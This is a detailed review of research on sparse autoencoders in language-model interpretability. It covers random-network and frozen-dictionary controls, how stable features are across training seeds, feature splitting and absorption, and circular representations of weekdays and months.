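An automated score called fuzzing measured how interpretable the latents were. A language model, here Llama 3.1 70B, reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a short explanation of what the latent responds to. The model then receives texts with some tokens marked by special characters. The latent is active on the marked tokens in only some of these texts, and the model must identify those correctly marked texts using only the explanation. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect explanations give 1.

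Heap and colleagues scored 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. On the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as models grew. Reconstruction measures showed a similar pattern. The random networks were generally closer to the trained one than to the noise control in explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces. The pattern was the same when the researchers trained the SAEs on ten times as much data for two of the models, and when they varied the dictionary size on another.

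The noise control sets a floor for the score that is easy to beat, because every occurrence of a token gets a new random vector. The activations therefore contain no information about which words are in the text, and no explanation in terms of words could succeed. The fully random network also starts from meaningless vectors, but it uses the same vector whenever a token recurs. This consistency was enough to bring the scores close to those of a trained model, even after the vectors passed through random layers.

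### What the interpretability score measures

A fuzzing score depends on the explanation as well as on the latent. One latent in the trained Pythia-6.9B responds to part of names such as Kreikas and Kregen. Its generated explanation wrongly described words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition or renewal, but scored 0.96. Another latent's printed examples all mention Procter & Gamble, and its explanation, which described fragments of words, scored 0.71. The first explanation is worse but scored higher, presumably because "Re" still helps to locate the right token.

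The score was also insensitive to how well an SAE reconstructs activations. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with a very small dictionary and only four active latents gave clearly worse reconstructions than the standard SAEs, but their explanations scored about as well.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in which tokens activate a latent. For each latent, they added up its activation on each distinct token in its strongest examples and calculated the entropy of those totals. The entropy is zero if all the activation falls on a single token, and rises as it spreads over more of them. Entropy increased from the early layers to the later ones in trained models, but was generally lower in random models and did not increase in this way. The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone does not indicate an abstract feature.

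The nine latents printed as examples from random versions of Pythia-6.9B all respond to single tokens, including "papers", "tasks" and "small". One fires on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the company name Stark Raving Solutions. The explanation generated for it describes a concept (individuals or entities with authority over something), but the latent responds to a string of letters.

Entropy and score are most informative together. In random networks, latents that spread over more tokens were harder to explain. The trained network also had latents that spread over many tokens but were still explained well. One in layer 16 responds to numbers, and most of its printed examples are street addresses in European cities. Its entropy is 0.41, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 for the two latents printed from layer 0, and its explanation scored 0.96. The random versions produced few, if any, latents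 like this. This is evidence that training creates units that don't come from the tokens alone, though it is based on one model family and one explaining model.

### Where the structure in a random network comes from

Heap and colleagues consider two possible sources. The first is the text itself. Language comes divided into tokens, and any particular word is absent from most sentences, so the input may already consist of sparse features in superposition. Random layers could then simply pass this structure on. For a layer that only multiplies by a matrix W, the argument takes one line. If an activation is x = Dz + noise, where z lists the strengths of a few active features and the columns of D are their directions, then

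Wx = (WD)z + W·noise.

The same features are active at the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. An SAE that could find them before the layer has a good chance of finding them after it.

Real layers are nonlinear, so the researchers also tried a small example. They compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the result through a random MLP with a ReLU. When plotted, the inputs formed one arm for each feature. The arms were still there in the output, with fewer points between them.

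That thinning out suggests the second hypothesis, that random networks add sparse structure of their own. To test this, the researchers generated data from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and compared it with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. SAEs needed much less activity to describe the sparse data than to describe the noise equally well. Passing both through a random two-layer MLP removed most of this difference, and SAEs could describe even the output from pure noise fairly sparsely. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method of representing words, also became easier to describe sparsely after a random MLP.

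These experiments show that both explanations are possible, but Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in a transformer. The second explanation has more serious consequences for separateness, because if an SAE can describe transformed noise with a few active latents, a good sparse description is not evidence that the data consist of separate features.

Some tests find a clear gap between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found clearly higher interpretability scores in a one-layer transformer after training than before it, which fits the wider gap that Heap and colleagues saw in small models. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues attribute the chess result to a difference between chess and language. A rare word often stands for a rare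 concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. A fork also depends on the position produced by many earlier moves, so no single token in the record of a game marks it, and random weights are unlikely to compute it.

### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. They began with artificial activations whose features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more with it.

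When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real data. TopK now recovered 43 per cent and the other designs 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common features, while explained variance was about 71 per cent.

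An SAE can reconstruct the data well while recovering few of the features, partly because some features occur much more often than others. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences. An SAE that learns those features and approximates the rest with arbitrary combinations can explain much of the variance.

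The test may have been harder than real activations in one respect, because its active features interfered more with one another. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.1, so 19 other active features of similar strength disturb the estimate of any one feature by about √19 × 0.1, or 44 per cent of its strength. For 160 random features in 2,304 dimensions, the width of the language model in the next experiment, the figure would be 26 per cent. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that recovery was possible and that explained variance did not distinguish the SAEs that achieved it from those that didn't.

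The researchers then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and built three handicapped versions:

- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary vectors keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each dictionary vector can move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
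- In the frozen encoder, each latent reads a fixed random direction, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with a fully trained SAE on several standard tests. In sparse probing, researchers choose the latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without a given property, such as positive sentiment, and train a simple classifier on them. Guessing would score 0.5. In causal editing, they try to change the model's answer about one attribute of a subject by swapping in latent values from another subject. For example, an edit to the country of Paris should make the model place the city in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen attribute and at leaving the others alone. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents.

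| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88 on an automated interpretability test, in which a language model had to predict from an explanation of a latent whether a text activates it. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

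These results don't support saying that the baselines match the fully trained SAE. No single baseline is close on every test, and the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each one. With three seeds per condition, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Three seeds give little statistical power, so the remaining comparisons don't establish equality.

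The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to the start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so every dictionary vector can move much closer to a real feature than chance would place it. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity from 0.6 to 0.31, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With completely frozen directions, it was 0.56 or below. Causal editing in this layer therefore depends on learned directions, although a modest amount of learning is enough.

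Elsewhere, the editing test barely distinguishes trained SAEs from frozen ones. In a later layer of Gemma, every SAE of either kind scored between 0.49 and 0.51. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on the editing test, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. A plausible reason is that the score averages how well an edit alters the chosen attribute and how well it preserves the others, so an edit that changes nothing scores 0.5.

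The frozen encoder is the closest real case to the Gaussian example. Each latent measures activations along a random direction, and a threshold makes the latents sparse. Even so, about 30 per cent of them scored above 0.7 for interpretability. The activations came from a trained network, in which similar texts have similar activations, so the inputs furthest along a random direction will sometimes share a topic. A coherent set of top examples can therefore come from a direction that has no special role in the network.

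On Gemma's activations, frozen versions of the TopK SAE also stayed competitive. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success with known features was an artefact of the artificial data. That does not follow, because by their own argument these tests can't show which SAE has recovered the true features. TopK may still do better on real activations in a way that none of the tests detects.

### Controlling for chance associations

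An SAE with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that correlate with almost any property by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method designed for this problem, Model-X knockoffs. For each latent, the method generates an artificial partner, the knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own with the property under study. A classifier then learns to predict the property from the latents and knockoffs together. For latent j, with weight βⱼ in the classifier and β̃ⱼ for its knockoff, the method computes

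Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, its knockoff is as likely to get the larger weight as it is, so Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are flukes. The method selects latents above the lowest cutoff t at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

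This keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 10 per cent, as long as the knockoffs have the right distribution.

Enkhbayar used the 512 most active of the 32,768 latents in an existing SAE for one layer of Pythia-70M. The task was to classify 4,096 film-review sentences as positive or negative. The method selected 129 of these latents, or 25.2 per cent, at a cutoff of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents had values of −0.158 or lower.

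Enkhbayar describes the other 75 per cent as noise or spurious correlations, but the test only shows whether a latent helps to predict sentiment when the others are available. A good latent for dates or legal terms should fail it. So could two latents for praise that always fire together, since neither adds information that the other lacks. The 10 per cent guarantee is also uncertain, because Enkhbayar built the knockoffs as if the latents followed a Gaussian distribution, whereas an SAE's latents are often exactly zero.

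Passing the test does not show that training produced the latent, either. A latent in a random network that fires on the token "terrible" would predict negative reviews quite well. Running the same procedure on Pythia's step-0 checkpoint would show how many of the 129 discoveries depend on training, but the study does not include this comparison.

### How far the defence of sparse autoencoders goes

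Single-token latents found in a random network may accurately describe that network, since even untrained layers keep different tokens apart. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this interpretation and say their results do not imply that SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from trained models.

Contributors to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* used a similar argument against an early version of the study. They blamed the interpretability score, since a latent that fires on one token is the easiest kind to explain. They also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had run a random control in 2023, using an untrained one-layer model. Many of its latents fired on single tokens such as "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for them.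 One contributor said a random transformer would not yield a latent for position in the text, but that depends on the architecture, since an untrained GPT-2 already has position vectors.

This defence explains why single-token latents appear in random networks and why they score highly, and the difference in entropy supports it. But if it is right, a high average score is no evidence of learned features. The defence is weaker where the input had no sparse features to preserve, as with the Gaussian noise that became easier to describe after a random MLP. It also does not explain the interpretable latents of the frozen encoder, whose directions were random and so cannot have accurately represented the network's own units.

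Even a faithful tool may find features that the model doesn't use. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods which decompose activations in isolation are likely to find features of the activations, meaning patterns that help describe their statistics, instead of the features that the model's computations use. A trained network also carries token identities in its activations, and an SAE could describe them correctly in a late layer even if no later computation used them.

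### Which tests depend on learning

Reconstruction, average interpretability scores and probing with a single latent are weak evidence of learned units, because random networks or random dictionaries come close to the trained result on each. Some geometric patterns are weak evidence for the same reason. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues re-examined a finding that a language model represents categories of concepts as polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces and sharp corners. Random concepts gave the same geometry. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a few random vectors of equal length are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their tips are almost equally far apart and form a nearly regular shape, whatever the vectors represent.

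A test discriminates better when the answer can't be determined from the tokens alone. For example, researchers can check whether a latent separates two senses of one word, as the latent for "firm" came to do during training, or whether it groups many different words under an explanation that also predicts new cases. They need to run the same test on a random network, because its attention layers also mix in earlier tokens and make its activations depend somewhat on context.

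Researchers can test whether a trained network uses a latent by removing that one latent and measuring a specific change in the network's predictions. This is a stricter test than the editing score, which uses a trained mask that can combine many latents, including random ones. Researchers need to compare the effect with that of removing random latents, as Ge and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement. A random network can't serve as a comparison because its predictions are already useless.

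Comparing checkpoints is the most direct control for learning, since the model at step 0 has the same architecture as the finished model and is run on the same text. Some latents present at step 0 fade during training, so a match between the first and last checkpoints does not by itself prove that a unit was there throughout. The frozen SAEs instead test how much of a result depends on the directions the SAE learned. No study described here runs both trained and frozen SAEs on both trained and random networks.

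Even a latent that passed all of these tests might not be a separate unit. Suppose a network learns a smooth scale of politeness that no random network has and that later layers use. A latent that activates only past two standard deviations on this scale would respond to many different words, have a good explanation and change the model's predictions when removed. It would be a learned feature, but its on-off appearance would come from the threshold.

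## Whether repeated analyses find the same units

If a network contains a fixed list of features and SAEs recover it, a second SAE trained on the same activations with a different random seed should find the same list. An SAE with a larger dictionary should add missing features without changing the ones already found.

### The same activations with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose paired latents across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder vectors and once on the encoder vectors, which are the weights each latent applies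 to the activation. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Chance can't explain overlaps of this size, because a random direction in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15 to the closest of 32,768 other random directions.

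Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and found that about 35 per cent of latents were missing from all eight of the other SAEs. If every latent had the same independent 42 per cent chance of appearing in each new SAE, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight, so some latents reappear far more reliably than others. Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active at a time, and it rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

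Latents without a counterpart could still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automated test. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague explanation about characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have learned that a latent for these citations could be found. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but doesn't give a universal list of what the network uses.

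### Which latents return

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent, they estimated the probability that another SAE contains one with a similar decoder vector, again with a cutoff of 0.7. The average probability was about 0.75. This is higher than in the Pythia and Llama experiments, but the model, layer and dictionary size differ, and the criterion ignores the encoder.

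The average covers latents that vary widely in stability. About 52 per cent were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. With more training, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

Switching off stable latents had a much larger effect on reconstruction and on the model's next-token loss than switching off unstable ones. This was true even though Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many unstable latents, to allow for their being active on only 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. The experiment measured average loss, so a latent that matters greatly on only a handful of texts would have little effect on the result. The latents' explanations also differed: the word "substring" appeared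 in 39 per cent of those for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively.

Stability also depends on the design of the SAE, as these results for the same layer of GPT-2 show.

| SAE | Latents active per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
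| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 penalty gives the most stable latents. It reconstructs worse than TopK when a similar number of latents is active, but this doesn't fully explain its stability. It is still more stable when it reconstructs about as well as TopK, though it then needs nearly three times as many active latents (91 rather than 32).

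### Splitting and absorption

Enlarging a dictionary can split one latent into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters, that split into three in a larger SAE. One responded to letters, one to digits and one to encoded text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B had two latents for words beginning with L, where one might expect a single latent. One responded to capital L and the other to lowercase l.

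Splitting does little harm to interpretation if the narrower latents together cover what the broad one did. But it makes the number of features depend on the size of the dictionary and on what counts as a split. Chanin and colleagues tested whether adding another latent to a small classifier made it clearly better at detecting a letter. *Tree SAE* (2026) reuses this test and sets the cutoff at an increase of 0.03 in the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected.

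Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent seems to track a concept but doesn't activate on some examples, where a more specific latent represents the concept instead. Absorption happens because it makes the SAE's description sparser. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and t, each of length one, and both are present at strength 1 when the model reads the word "short". Two separate latents reproduce s + t with a total strength of 2. A single latent with the direction (s + t)/√2 reproduces it with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller L1 penalty and uses one active latent instead of two. The general "starts with S" latent must then stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would contain s twice.

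Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features in perpendicular directions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the specific feature's latent combined both directions, and the general feature's latent no longer responded when the specific feature was present.

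In Gemma-2-2B, one latent detected words beginning with S with an F1 score of 0.81 but did not activate on "short". The model could still spell the word, and a linear probe could read its first letter from the activation. A latent for "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the general latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Removing this latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. Removing everything in the latent except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

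They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and concluded that changing an SAE's size or sparsity is unlikely to fix it. The exception for "short" therefore arose because the SAE is trained to use few latents, and the network itself still had the information that the word begins with S.

### Adding, swapping and decomposing latents

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity with SAEs of different sizes, mainly eight on one layer of GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents.

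To test completeness, they used stitching, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the combined SAE now includes it twice, so they replaced the older counterparts with the new latent. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted the larger SAE's latents into these two groups by their similarity to the smaller SAE's latents, again with a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2.

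Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. The smaller SAE was therefore missing something, not just describing it more coarsely. This doesn't prove that every SAE is incomplete, since a large enough one might leave nothing out.

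Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Some of their latents each resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, as if they combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and shape. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, such as blue squares, and then needs only one active latent per object instead of two. Absorption also reduces the number of active latents, although here neither property implies the other.

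To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each decoder vector. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given explanations of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

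This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries often combine simpler ones, but it doesn't identify the simplest units. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors, and its latents depend on the dictionary size and sparsity level the researchers chose. The decomposition also doesn't show whether later layers of GPT-2 respond to Einstein as a whole or to the parts. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task, and are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

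### Whether there is a list to find

The strong view is that neural networks do learn discrete features. On this view, every intermediate result in the network's computation is a feature with its own direction, a person could understand each feature on its own, and a complete list of features would describe the whole computation. Paulo and Belrose say this assumption underlies the hope of listing every feature in a model and then checking safety properties, such as that the model will never lie.

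Critics accept only the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that some features are directions. They also doubt that there is a natural level at which concepts divide into simple ones. "Dog" could be one feature, or each breed could have its own. A dictionary with a latent for every training input would reconstruct those inputs perfectly with one latent active at a time, but it would explain nothing.

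Another objection is that a computation can use internal quantities that correspond to nothing in the text, such as a count of how many times it has repeated a step. Researchers who judge latents by the texts that activate them would probably dismiss such a unit as uninterpretable. A network may also follow a rule without representing it. For example, the combined effect of many weights could make it put adjectives before nouns, with no direction that represents the rule.

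A defender of the strong view can answer the last objection by arguing that the rule lies in the connections between features. The list of features would still include every part, but describing the computation would also require an account of how the features interact. The objection about natural levels is more serious for the claim that features are separate, because it applies even if every feature is a direction.

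A more modest position is that latents can be useful as cases to check even when the network doesn't compute with them. In the example with coloured shapes, suppose the network uses colour and shape as two separate properties. A researcher with nine latents, one for each combination, can still check how the network behaves on blue squares, red circles and every other combination in the data. But the nine latents don't help predict how the network handles a purple square, whereas an account in terms of colour and shape would at least predict how it handles the shape. On this position, disagreement between dictionaries matters less for describing known behaviour than for predicting new behaviour.

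### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Some researchers reply that the instability comes from poor training methods. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that consistency between runs should be a standard test of SAEs, and that high consistency is achievable. They pair the latents of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm and average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80.

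This figure is an average, so it isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, which is the share of pairs above a cutoff. If three quarters of the latents matched at 0.97 and the rest at 0.3, the average would also be 0.80. But agreement seems higher in this experiment, since 83 per cent of the pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose and a different part of the network. They also chose the settings that gave the most consistent results for each type of SAE, so 0.80 is an achievable level of agreement rather than a typical one.

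Common latents were again more reliable. The 33 most frequent had an average similarity of 0.96 to their partners, while the 127 rarest averaged only 0.51. Paired latents with more similar directions also tended to have more similar meanings. When a language model rated how similar the paired latents' explanations were from 1 to 10, the pairs closest in direction averaged 8.3 and the least close averaged 1.7.

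Song and colleagues support their case with a uniqueness theorem. Suppose that two dictionaries of d vectors both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k vectors at a time, and that in neither dictionary can two different combinations of this size produce the same activation. Then the dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their vectors, if the data include a suitable set of

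k · C(d, k)²

examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k vectors from d. With 16,384 vectors and only three active, this comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ examples, while the SAEs on Pythia received 500 million tokens. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the theorem gives a sufficient number. The condition of perfect reconstruction is a greater obstacle, since SAEs on language models don't meet it. The theorem also starts from data that really are sparse combinations of a fixed dictionary, so it can't show that a network's activations have this form.

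In a synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. In so few dimensions, two unrelated random dictionaries would score roughly 0.6 after matching, so the L1 SAEs may have recovered very little.

Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1 on Pythia too, which conflicts with the results of Paulo and Belrose and of Gerasimov and colleagues. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) does not resolve the conflict, but it reports a suggestion from a discussion of the earlier work that dead latents, which never activate, could explain it. Dead latents get no training signal, so they are unlikely to match between runs. If 80 per cent of an SAE's latents match at 0.9 and the other 20 per cent are dead and match at 0.1, the average falls to 0.74. The ranking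 of two designs can therefore depend on how many dead latents each has and whether the researchers count them.

Brzozowski and Chung mainly criticize the archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a more stable design. Each of its dictionary vectors must be a weighted average of representative data points, with at most a small deviation. In the published comparisons, every run started from the same dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began. Their agreement at the end was therefore no evidence that they had converged.

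Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M from different starting dictionaries. The average distance between runs, measured as one minus the cosine similarity of the closest match, fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training. It fell further, to about 0.17, for ordinary TopK SAEs. Ordinary SAEs started from identical dictionaries also agreed better than archetypal ones. The experiment used only 50 million tokens and one layer, but it shows why a consistency score should be reported with the runs' starting dictionaries.

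Other proposals start from different weights. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrains each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to have a dot product of exactly one. With a dictionary of about 4,000 latents, this reduced the share of dead latents from about 20 per cent to nearly zero. With a larger dictionary, it made independent runs more similar throughout training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, but some of its latents drifted towards less reproducible directions during training, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

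### What disagreement and agreement can show

If SAEs disagree, either the network has no fixed list of features or the SAEs don't all recover it, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Researchers can test these possibilities separately with synthetic data whose features are known.

Gerasimov and colleagues built activations from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with eight active at a time and 20 of the features lying in a single plane. TopK SAEs found the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane had about a 25 per cent chance of reappearing in another run. Those 20 features were real, but the data determined their plane better than the directions within it, as with equally strong patterns in a linear network. For example, if two features at right angles in a plane are both active at strength 1, their sum is the same vector as a single feature halfway between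 them at strength 1.41.

Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The unstable latents occupied a region with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones did, and its main directions in one SAE also described it well in others. But the region still had about 60 per cent as many effective dimensions as the whole space, so it is far less specific than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way. The region could also contain concepts that vary continuously, which different sets of latents can divide up equally well.

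Extra latents cause disagreement even without such a plane. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 features. The SAEs' average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but their average similarity to each other was only 0.77, because the extra latents could duplicate the features in different ways. Researchers don't know how many features a language model has, so they can't rule out this disagreement by matching the number of latents to the number of features.

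Seed dependence is therefore weak evidence that separate features don't exist, but stronger evidence against treating any particular latent as one, especially a rare latent known from a single run.

When Gerasimov and colleagues applied their method to a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated explanations could still score well. Reproducible latents thus depend on something that training put into the network, but it need not be a set of separate units. Absorption lowers the SAE's loss, so independent runs can all learn the same exception for "short". Similarly, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data, as long as the amount of variation differs between directions. This is true even for a smooth cloud of points with no separate parts.

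## Concepts that vary continuously and how sparse dictionaries cut them up

Latents that reappear in every run may still represent a concept that varies smoothly. Temperature, age and time of day all vary smoothly, and a network may represent each along a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold. An SAE has to represent the manifold with individual latents, and how many it uses may depend more on the SAE than on the network.

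### The weekday circle and its causal test

In 2024, Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find circular representations in language models. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the result. In GPT-2, the weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for weekdays and months.

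A two-dimensional shape could still be two ordinary features side by side. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never present together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and dog breeds with one direction each would never occur together. A circle is not reducible, because its two coordinates depend on each other and are usually both present. If the horizontal coordinate of a point on the unit circle is 0.6, the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8. Real activations meet these definitions to varying degrees, so they scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on both properties. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

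To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. They then took the activation at the token for the day, moved its position on the circle to that of another day, and replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the relative scores of the models' possible answers almost as much as copying the whole activation from a question about the other day, so two numbers were nearly enough to specify the day for the later layers. When they also tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

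GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

The researchers also checked whether positions between the days have meaning. In their original plots, the weekdays formed seven clusters with nothing between them. When they ran Mistral on phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", the activations shifted towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. Olah had asked for this kind of evidence, but it comes from phrases written for this experiment, and the researchers plotted the positions without testing whether later layers use them.

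### From a circle to a sum

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B answers such questions, the month and the number to be added come together in layer 18, at the last token of the question. A circular arrangement of the answers can't be read reliably at that token until layers 22 to 25. Unlike the small transformer trained on modular addition, Llama-3.1-8B doesn't get the answer by rotating around the circle.

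Between reading a month and answering with one, the model adds ordinary numbers. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, because August is the eighth month. Counting cases where it instead answered 114, as it sometimes did, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of examples, and it never answered with a month. Conversely, copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they gave different numbers when copied into an addition problem, so the model had not yet reduced them to a position in the year.

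This limits what the earlier causal test can show. The circle can pass the day or month in the question to later layers even if the model does the arithmetic elsewhere. The two studies used different versions of Llama, and Feucht and colleagues examined only one model and only questions that count forwards.

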